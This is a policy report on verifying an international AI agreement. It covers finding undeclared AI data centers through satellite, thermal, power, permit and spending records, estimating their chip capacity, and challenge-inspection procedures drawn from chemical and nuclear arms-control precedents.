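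The image resolution an analyst needs depends on what they are looking for. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten meters, are enough to spot cleared land and new buildings. Recognizing generators or substations requires pixels of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost $144 million, and the images might not be sharp enough to show this equipment. A state with its own satellites would not have to buy images but would still have to examine them.

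Software could do the initial screening, but the Federation's study describes automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual so far. False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a program examines 10,000 large industrial buildings, 5 of which house undeclared AI chips. If it detects 80% of those sites and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings, it produces 4 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. Sharper images of all the flagged buildings would cost a government very little and would eliminate some of the false alarms, but photographs of a roof cannot establish what is inside.

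Images are most useful during construction, when the changes are large and take months. Analysts can follow the clearing of the land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and the arrival of cooling equipment. Before the roof goes on, they may be able to tell from the foundations how many rows of racks the builder plans. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, took more than two years from land clearing to its first working building, and Huawei's in Horinger took 20 months. A verifier who recognized such a project early would have time to act before anyone used the site to train a model. An operator who puts chips into an existing building gives much less warning. Smaller data centers are often in existing buildings, so the Federation's study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

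### Heat

Thermal satellites record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so they can show whether a building is in use. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, whose 3.5-meter resolution is enough to distinguish individual buildings but not to count fans. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images often reveal the start of operations days or weeks before any public announcement. This claim comes from the company selling the images. The Federation's study leaves thermal images to future research.

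Heat alone does not show that a site is an AI data center. Cryptocurrency mines also turn electricity into heat, and DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, a thermal-imaging satellite company, plans to monitor steel and cement works, which give off heat too. Clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light. SatVu hopes that a future group of satellites will pass over a site up to 20 times a day, which would give more chances of a clear view.

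Ordinary satellite images can also show that a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored streaks on the fans. Turning blades leave these streaks because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. These signs show that the cooling system is on, but not how many chips it cools.

Analysts of nuclear sites have more experience with concealment than analysts of AI data centers, who have mostly studied sites whose owners did not try to conceal anything. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes an experiment in which analysts combined thermal images with optical images and open sources to look for signs of nuclear weapons work. The visible signs were so subtle, varied and deliberately obscured that no automatic method could determine whether a site was making weapons.

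### Power, permits and purchases

A site that uses hundreds of megawatts usually needs new power lines, and the utility's plans for them can reveal a project long before construction starts. Flatwater Free Press' *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln* describes a proposal that Google had not made public. The newspaper obtained documents that were shared at a private meeting of a public power district and named a power developer and a pipeline company as partners. Several organizations had records of the project, but reporters saw them only because a source handed them over.

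A large new electrical load could also be a smelter, a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and a small cluster would hardly stand out in grid records.

Some developers build their own power plants, which are large, visible and often need permits. In January 2026 the developer Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 933-megawatt gas plant at its Goodnight campus in Texas, according to Cleanview, a market research firm. But the plant does not have to be next to the data center. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee across the state border in Mississippi. A government may also have power that no civilian record includes. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think it would be difficult but feasible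 for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts of power in secret.

In the United States, even a data center that draws all its power from the grid normally needs an air quality permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number and size of the planned generators. Owners often buy enough backup to cover the site's peak load, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to that load, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Applications can also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings. But many governments do not publish permits, and a state that leaves a site off its declaration is unlikely to put the site's permit online. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

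Data centers need transformers, chillers, generators and other specialized equipment, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites. For example, if a manufacturer had delivered transformers with a capacity of 200 megawatts to a cold store that needs 15, the verifier would have a good reason to ask what the rest was for. Most purchases would be less revealing, because hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers buy the same equipment. A country with its own manufacturers could also keep the sales records from foreigners.

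Spending could also reveal an undeclared data center. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction and land. A site with 200 megawatts of equipment would therefore cost about $7.6 billion. A listed company would struggle to keep that much spending out of its accounts, but a ministry with a secret budget might manage it. Baker and colleagues propose that auditors check whether an organization's cash flows are consistent, but warn that the documents could be forged.

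### How Epoch AI estimates a site's size

Epoch AI combines many of these sources in its AI data centers database, which began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Epoch investigates each site roughly as follows.

1. Researchers find the site through news, company announcements, other databases or social media. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found cleared land with large buildings on it, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.
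2. They use a series of images to date the land clearing, the roofs and the installation of equipment, and look for permits and company statements.
3. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans.
4. They convert the cooling capacity into IT power, the power capacity of the computing equipment alone.
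5. They infer which chips the site contains from what its owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale.
6. They convert the IT power into a number of chips, and that number into H100e.

The main formulas are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

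H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The equipment overhead covers processors, memory, networking and everything else in the computing halls, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for many chips. The last formula divides by an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. To find the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information.

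If the cooling equipment implies an IT power of 100 megawatts and the owner was buying B200s, rated at 1,000 watts, the site would hold about 57,000 chips, or 132,000 H100e. If the chips were really H100s, rated at 700 watts, the site would look the same from above, but the same formula would give only 82,000 H100e.

Epoch AI warns that a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. It still expects the estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the real cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit these figures, so the agreement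 is weaker evidence of how accurate the model would be at a new site.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

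Spare cooling equipment can also make a data center's IT power look higher than it is. At Google's Omaha site, the researchers counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit documents imply almost the same figure, but Epoch AI's database entry, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building. Unless one of these figures is wrong, more than half of the building's cooling capacity is spare, and an estimate based on the towers alone would be more than twice its actual IT power.

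Epoch AI compares sources when it has several. Six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. But sources are not always independent. Epoch AI lists the draft basis of the Omaha air permit as its source for a data center similar to the one in Omaha, so a mistake about Omaha could affect both estimates.

### How many chips a megawatt can run

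Even a perfect power estimate leaves the computing capacity uncertain, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Google's Omaha site has an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts per H100e.

The table compares this site with others in Epoch AI's database, including two more in Nebraska, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln*. The figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's overview of the database. All power figures are for computing equipment only.

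| Site | IT power in megawatts | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | 237 | 101,000 | 2.35 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Google Lincoln | 141 | 198,000 | 0.71 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 0.44 |

Papillion and Omaha are in the same state and have the same owner and IT power, but Omaha has almost twice the computing capacity because its chips are newer. Lincoln matches Omaha's capacity with 40% less power. A verifier who measured 237 megawatts at an unknown site would need to know which chips its owner could get to tell whether it held 100,000 H100e or several times as many.

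Suppose a chip account suggests someone has hidden 500,000 H100e at one site. They would need about 595 megawatts of IT power at Omaha's present ratio, or 218 megawatts at the 2028 ratio. If the builder used cooling towers like Omaha's, which handle about 30 megawatts each, analysts would be looking for at least 20 towers in the first case and 8 in the second.

The 2028 ratio is an average over old and new buildings, and a new hidden site might contain only new chips. Epoch AI expects Omaha's fifth building to add 401,000 H100e with 79 megawatts, or 0.2 kilowatts per H100e. At that ratio, 500,000 H100e would need about 99 megawatts, and four towers could be enough. These figures are projections. The land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty in May 2026, and Google could change its plans or its chips.

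Estimates of present capacity also depend on assumptions about the chips. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer*, which shows annotated images of each site, has listed 108,000 H100e at Omaha for May 2026, while the main entry lists 88,000 for the same month. Both give the IT power as 158 megawatts, so the 23% difference in capacity doesn't come from different readings of the images.

A verifier therefore has to keep updating its search criteria. If it investigates every unexplained site above 200 megawatts, it might find a cluster of 500,000 H100e one year and miss one of the same capacity two years later. The power needed also depends on which chips a country can get. At Horinger's ratio, a country limited to Huawei's present chips would need more than 1,000 megawatts for 500,000 H100e, which would be far easier to spot.

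### Studies of sites that nobody hid

Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025)). By mid-September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November it had 96 sites, and the latest coverage estimate, from 6 November, was 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

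That 45% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Some of the missing capacity is therefore in places its researchers know about or could easily find. But most searches began with an announcement, a news story or an entry in another database, all of which a state hiding a data center would try to prevent. Epoch AI also expects some sites to be too obscure to find, and warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity.

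The Federation of American Scientists' study tested satellite images on two well-known sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, first compared the builder's announcements with images of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had also promised in October 2024 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which the images made implausible. It later gave December 2026 as its target for the first phase.

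Images from May 2024, five months before the public announcement, already show two fenced construction yards at the Ajman site. Nothing in them would have led an analyst to expect a data center. The author could interpret them because Khazna later revealed what it was building.

The second site was xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The author identified its cooling equipment, turbines and three substations, and inferred from the size of the third substation that it could supply about 150 megawatts. The local utility had announced an additional supply of 150 megawatts. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. They were consistent with the site's published capacity of 300 megawatts but much less precise.

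Colossus is also the study's best example of images revealing something a company had not reported. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October shows 12. However, people already knew the address and had commissioned the flight to look for turbines.

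The Federation's study concludes that satellite images are good for tracking construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. This judgment is based on two cases and professional experience rather than a measured detection rate. Researchers could measure that rate by giving analysts a region with several data centers whose locations they did not know, and counting how many they found.

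Richardson, Yi and colleagues show how much public sources can reveal without satellites in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). In 2024 they searched for computing projects in 193 countries other than the United States, starting with an AI search tool, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They wanted to find out which governments might have legal authority over these projects through the companies that operate them. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value.

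Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They also had to use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, because the number of chips had not been published for most projects. Some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers, and the gaps are particularly large for China. Some of the 775 entries cover several sites, and others are cloud services or plans that may never go ahead, so the total is not a count of buildings. A verifier could use the dataset to find projects missing from a declaration, but could not treat a country's absence from it as evidence that the country has no data centers.

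The United States can claim legal authority over its companies' conduct abroad, so it could require them to report the data centers they operate in other countries, even if the host state has declared nothing. The requirement would not cover sites run by the host state itself, which would worry a rival most.

These catalogs may be most useful as a record of what existed before an agreement. No treaty exists yet, so owners who build data centers today have little reason to hide them from a verifier. If a state later left one of these sites off its declaration, the verifier could point to old images, permits and press releases. The catalogs will help less with sites built after the agreement, or with chips that their owner moves to a new site.

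### When the host state tries to hide the site

When it launched its database, Epoch AI argued that large data centers can be found because it's "hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep their equipment from overheating. This is convincing for the sites it was describing, some of which were approaching a gigawatt, but less so for a 100-megawatt site whose owner has planned for satellite surveillance.

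Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they do not readily show the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation accepts in its study that no image can show the chips, but argues that images provide an independent check on visible construction and a basis for rough estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible, since a rough estimate can be enough to justify a closer look.

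Baker and colleagues, who include Heim, address the harder case of a state determined to conceal a violation. They treat satellite images, open sources and supplier information only as supplements to their six main layers of verification, because a state could clearly get around them. It could, for example, build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility, or divide the chips among many small sites that are each harder to notice. They count intelligence services as one of the six layers, since these also use human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations. But they call that layer's effectiveness unclear, and other states may find its results hard to check.

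Scher and Thiergart of MIRI have similar doubts. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, so they considered whether the cooling equipment might be distinctive enough to identify a site. They expect a capable state could hide the difference fairly easily, and that some high-performance chips will still work with air cooling. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

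Baker and colleagues themselves answer these doubts by pointing out that concealment has drawbacks. Few companies have experience with underwater data centers, so a state that hired one would create potential witnesses outside its own government. Building underground or in disguise would probably cost more and involve more people than building in the open. Any site must also release the heat from its chips. Even a search that rarely finds sites directly can therefore make a violator depend on more suppliers and more people who might talk.

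The strength of this reply depends on the violator and the size of the site. A company could rarely afford a secret tunnel and could not order its contractors to keep quiet. A state can spend more. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run that costs 30% more because its chips are spread across 20 places, and judge that a government intent on cheating could easily afford it. A state may also have secure military sites and staff who already work in secrecy, so the extra witnesses may be few and loyal.

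Outside searches are a weak check against small, scattered clusters because a small site needs little disguise. Running many sites at once would create more witnesses, but most of them might know about only one site.

Outside searches work best for finding a single large site, particularly while it is under construction. A verifier who found an undeclared building with cooling for 200 megawatts would have good reason to suspect it and would know its exact location. Someone would still have to go inside to learn whether the building contained AI chips.

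## Demanding access to a suspected site

Suppose satellite images show an undeclared building with a 50-megawatt power supply and matching cooling, and the host state says it is a cold store. Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so the verifier needs a separate right to enter this one. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any suspected site, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for such visits. In 1984 the United States proposed that the convention allow inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal. The negotiators kept the idea but gave the inspected state up to five days to grant access and many ways to protect its secrets.

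### From request to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state request an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. The requesting state applies to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a committee of member states. It must name the rule that the other state may have broken and give the information behind its suspicion. States should first try to resolve doubts by questioning the other state, which has ten days to answer, but they can skip this step.

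The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead, so a few allies can't protect a suspected state.

The timetable is in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The requesting state may withhold the exact location at first, but the inspected state must learn it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. With the shortest notice, the deadlines after that notification are:

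- Hour 12: the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, such as an airport.
- Hour 24: the inspected state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site.
- Hour 48: the inspectors reach the site's perimeter and begin watching the exits themselves.
- Hour 120: the inspectors get access inside the perimeter.

Most of the wait before inspectors get access allows time for a dispute over the site's boundary. The requesting state draws a line around the site, at least 10 meters outside any building. The inspected state may propose a different line if it encloses all of the first. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's line stands. During the dispute, the inspectors can take air and soil samples in a 50-meter band outside that line.

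Access to most declared plants is much faster. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the briefing before they enter can last at most three hours. They are therefore inside within 39 hours of the shortest notice. An AI agreement could set a similarly short limit for access to suspected chips in a declared data center, since inspectors would already know the building.

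Inspectors may examine trucks and vans leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This exemption matters little for a large AI cluster because it has thousands of eight-chip servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms.

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they may see in each place. Under these managed access rules, the state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a room. It must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has covered is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover. It may protect national security, but may not use it as an excuse to conceal a violation.

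The state may also limit how many buildings or rooms inspectors can enter but let the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 40 rooms, 4 of which contain undeclared AI chips, and the inspectors may enter 10. If they choose at random, they have a 70% chance of entering at least one of the four. If all the chips are in one room, the chance is only 25%. Inspectors who can see where the largest power cables go would do better than chance.

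States also fear that inspectors will spy. The treaty bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from the team, even though the requesting state knows most about the suspicion. Inspectors may not keep material unrelated to the accusation. The requesting state may send an observer, but the inspected state can refuse to admit that person, and the final report then records the refusal. In an AI data center, inspectors could work with every screen switched off and still answer a narrow question, such as whether a hall contains more than 750 AI chips. They would still see the layout of the hardware, as in a routine inspection.

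The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. The team delivers a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, so that it can ask for the removal of unrelated secrets. In the final report, the team must also assess how much access the state gave. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

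### A procedure nobody has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2019, according to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) by Ralf Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and worked at the OPCW for 13 years. No later request appears to have become public. The OPCW still has to be ready for one, and it reported on its readiness to its Executive Council in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

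Syria was the obvious case for using the procedure. By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks there and growing doubts about its declaration. In 2013 the Executive Council had told the OPCW's staff to inspect any site in Syria that a member state identified as part of the chemical weapons program. This was a stronger power because the Council could not stop these inspections. Trapp reports that no state used it either.

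States seem to have feared the political risks, and also that an inspection that went badly would damage the procedure itself. Instead, the Director-General set up two special teams with Syria's consent, one to investigate the attacks and one to question the declaration. This got inspectors into the country, but the member states had not negotiated terms of reference for the teams. Their work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could more easily accuse them of bias.

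*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma. They bombed three sites instead, and the article questions the choice of one of them. An inspection might have shown whether that site was involved, but it would have given Syria days to prepare.

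Some officials and analysts warned early on that the procedure would lose its power to deter if nobody ever used it. An unused right can still deter if violators believe others will use it. That is hard to believe after Syria, where states had strong suspicions but did not use their right to inspect, even though no ally of Syria could have blocked it. An AI agreement could copy every rule in the annex and still have the same problem.

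### North Korea, 1993

The nuclear counterpart is the special inspection, which the IAEA can request when routine inspections don't give it enough information to verify a state's declaration. It first requested one at an undeclared site in 1993, in North Korea, and briefed the UN Security Council on the events that April (IAEA, 1993).

In May 1992 North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and the two did not match. The waste implied undeclared plutonium, and the declared plutonium implied waste the inspectors had not seen. The samples also suggested that there had been several operations. But the analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

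A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting a single kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so the inspectors looked for the waste. Satellite images drew their attention to two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear center. One was a building that two IAEA officials had visited in September 1992. They had seen a single story containing military equipment, but images taken during construction showed a lower story that landscaping had since hidden. The other place was laid out like a waste store. Images from that autumn showed that it was being covered with earth, the road had been removed and trees had been planted.

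The agency first asked informally for a visit, in late November, because it thought North Korea would find that easier to accept. It made a formal request on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. The IAEA's Board of Governors looked at the images in a closed session and, on 25 February, called for access. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board declared North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. By then, 51 days after the formal request, the inspectors still had no samples from either site.

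Because of the dispute, the agency also lost access to sites it had been inspecting. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported in November that North Korea was keeping inspectors out of the sites they normally visited. The IAEA later reported that no inspections had taken place since September and that safeguards at declared installations had deteriorated. A state may likewise respond to a demand for entry to a suspected AI data center by barring verifiers from its declared ones.

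The IAEA rejected the argument that military sites are exempt. Its Director General, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that if there was evidence that a site was relevant to nuclear activities, a state could not prevent an inspection by calling the site military or placing military equipment there. Otherwise, any violator could avoid inspection by putting a military fence around a site. Blix offered arrangements to protect legitimate secrets, and an AI agreement could include similar ones, such as screening off the inspectors' route across a base to the suspected data hall.

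### When refusal counts as evidence

The Board's finding did not say that North Korea had a bomb. It said that the state had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. If an agreement requires access, a refusal is a violation whatever the building contains. How strongly it suggests that the building contains something forbidden is a separate question, and depends on how often honest states refuse. If violators refuse with probability v and honest states with probability h, then

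odds of a violation after refusal = odds before × v/h.

Suppose earlier evidence gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a building houses undeclared chips. If 80% of violators and 10% of honest states would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. If inspections exposed so many secrets that 40% of honest states would refuse, the same refusal would raise the chance only to 33%. Managed access limits this exposure, which gives honest states less reason to refuse and makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Nobody knows the real refusal rates, but this effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

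In North Korea, the samples and images were already strong evidence before the refusal. An AI verifier would often have weaker evidence, because a gap in the chip account does not identify a particular building and cooling equipment has many uses. The agreement should therefore set out in advance what happens after a refusal.

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's Executive Council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring the state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow individual states to sabotage or attack AI facilities if they had credible evidence of dangerous activities. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq, where failure to comply with UN inspections eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998. If a refusal left a 33% chance of a violation, an attack would hit an innocent site two times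 out of three. A more proportionate first response would be to count the building as full of chips in the chip account. The state would then have a reason to let inspectors in and correct the figure.

### The challenge clause in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them much faster. The host state must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection. During that time, other states may watch the site, and their officials may search any person or vehicle leaving it. The draft also prohibits deliberate concealment from satellites and other national technical means. Landscaping like North Korea's could therefore be a violation before anyone excavated the site.

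The draft's weak point is its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The clause makes no exception for inspections on a Council member's own territory, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The Convention's rule that neither party may vote would not work here, because a dispute between the two would leave nobody to decide. The Council could instead add neutral members, or the agreement could let the United States and China each inspect the other without a vote. Both changes would remove a veto that the two countries may insist on before joining.

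The consensus rule also weakens the 24-hour limit. If the suspected site is in China or the United States, its government takes part in the Council's discussion and learns of the accusation before the 24 hours begin. The article that contains the challenge clause also requires the coalition's technical body to give both countries all the information it receives, so a state that submitted satellite images of a Chinese site would have to expect China to see them. The draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for an inspection. This discourages frivolous requests, but under the sharing rule an intelligence service may prefer to stay silent rather than reveal how it found a site. The closed session on North Korea shows that a governing body can examine secret images, but the aim there was to persuade other states, not to surprise the suspect.

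To prevent harassment, the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per year in any one country. Governments have argued over such limits before, notably in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. If all 20 inspections targeted the same site and each lasted 84 hours, inspectors would be there for 19% of the year. This would be a serious burden, but the site could keep working through much of it, and no challenge inspections would be left for the country's other sites that year.

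The quota hinders detection less when inspectors have better leads. If a country has 100 suspicious buildings and one of them is a hidden data center, 20 inspections chosen at random have a 20% chance of including it. If tips or images narrow the list to 25, the chance is 80%. In Syria, where the OPCW had about 100 suspected sites, visiting them all would have taken five years under a limit of 20 a year. The draft lets the Executive Council change the limit, but only by consensus, so a country with a veto could keep it in place.

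The inspected and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. This reduces the risk of spying, but a state could delay a visit by rejecting every qualified person. Under the draft, the technical body therefore helps states keep lists of approved inspectors. Those inspectors would also need visas and equipment in advance for the 24-hour limit to work.

### Neutral inspectors and automatic triggers

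In April 2026, about 60 students, researchers and arms control professionals spent two days studying data on earlier treaties at a workshop organized by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The centre's database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Three participants reported their results that June in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari).

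Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that who inspects depends heavily on the number of states in a treaty. In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, an institution supplies the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% in two-state treaties. They conclude that a worldwide AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, since hundreds of states can't easily arrange to inspect one another and would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

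These figures show what negotiators chose but don't show which inspectors found more violations. The MIRI draft is also a hybrid, since it has many members but gives two of them most of the power. The United States and China might not trust a neutral body enough to rely on it, and the draft lets both run their own verification alongside the coalition's.

Neutral inspectors could also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But counting chips and tracing power cables mostly requires electricians and data center technicians. The inspectorate would need costly AI specialists mainly to determine what the chips had been used for.

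In the database, all 10 clauses prohibiting interference with national technical means and all 7 prohibiting concealment come from two-state treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that protecting national technical means in a treaty among many states would be new. Scher and colleagues include both kinds of clause in their draft and cite similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty has many members but has not entered into force, so this precedent is untested.

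The Uppsala group observes that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect, which fits the Syrian case. Its main proposal is a global network that monitors electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

Automatic triggers would need a very low rate of false alarms. If the network checked 10,000 large electricity connections every month and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, it would cause 120 unnecessary inspections a year, six times the MIRI draft's limit of 20 for one country. Staying within that limit would require no more than one false alarm in 6,000 checks, but a stricter test would miss more real violations. A first alarm could instead trigger a written question, with an inspection only if the answer didn't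 explain the anomaly. This would reduce unnecessary visits but would give a violator time to prepare.

The group has not yet worked out how to calibrate the triggers, and states would probably argue over where to set them, as they now argue over accusations. Much of the data would come from the suspected state's own grid and companies, so a government hiding a data center could withhold or falsify that data. The triggers would probably work best with data from outside the suspected state, such as other states' records of chip exports.

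### A visit to a 50-megawatt hall

The supposed cold store could power about 37,200 H100s, at 1.34 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, they would fill 4,650 servers in about 1,160 racks. The state's chance of removing them unseen before inspectors enter depends on how much time it has and who is watching the exits.

There appears to be no published trial of how fast a crew can empty such a hall, so the speed here is an assumption. If two technicians need 20 minutes to disconnect a server and take it to a truck, forty technicians working around the clock would remove 60 servers an hour. The table shows the deadlines under the two agreements and how many chips this crew could remove by each deadline if nobody stopped it.

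| Hours after notice | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft | H100s removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Host state starts recording vehicles | Inspectors enter | 11,500 (31%) |
| 48 | Inspectors start watching the exits | | 23,000 (62%) |
| 120 | Inspectors enter | | All 37,200, by hour 78 |

Inspectors who got access after 24 hours would still find more than 25,000 chips, but after five days they might find none. Even a 24-hour limit is not a guarantee, since 130 technicians could empty the hall in that time.

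Early control of the exits would help more than slightly earlier access. If officials from a nearby embassy reached the gates after six hours and the host state let them search vehicles, the crew of 40 could get only about 2,900 chips out before then. The agreement could also prohibit the removal of any computing equipment after the notice. Each departing load of servers would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to know what was in the trucks. An honest operator would have to delay some repairs and deliveries for a few days.

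An empty hall would still contain evidence.

| What remains | What inspectors could learn | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The substation can deliver 50 megawatts, and each rack position has cables for about 36 kilowatts | A factory could need the substation, but not more than 1,000 such rack positions |
| Cooling | A water system could carry about 1,000 liters per second | The hall is new and waiting for its first chips; pumps with many running hours would contradict this |
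| Network cabling | Tens of thousands of fast links connected the servers | Another kind of supercomputer; a cryptocurrency mine needs far less |
| Floor | Marks show the number of racks, and the floor can bear racks of up to 1,500 kilograms | Many industrial floors are this strong |
| Records | Electricity bills, deliveries and repairs show when the hall was in use | The records may be false, so inspectors need copies from the utility and suppliers |

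The state could remove some of this evidence too. If disconnecting and removing each of 37,200 network links took one person five minutes, the work would add 3,100 hours, the same as removing the servers. A crew of about 52 could finish both jobs in five days, but not in one. Transformers, large pipes and cooling units would be much harder to remove, and their removal would leave gaps visible in satellite images. The electricity records would be the most useful evidence if the utility kept them outside the state's control. At full load, the hall would use about 36,500 megawatt-hours a month, which would be hard to explain if the building were a cold store.

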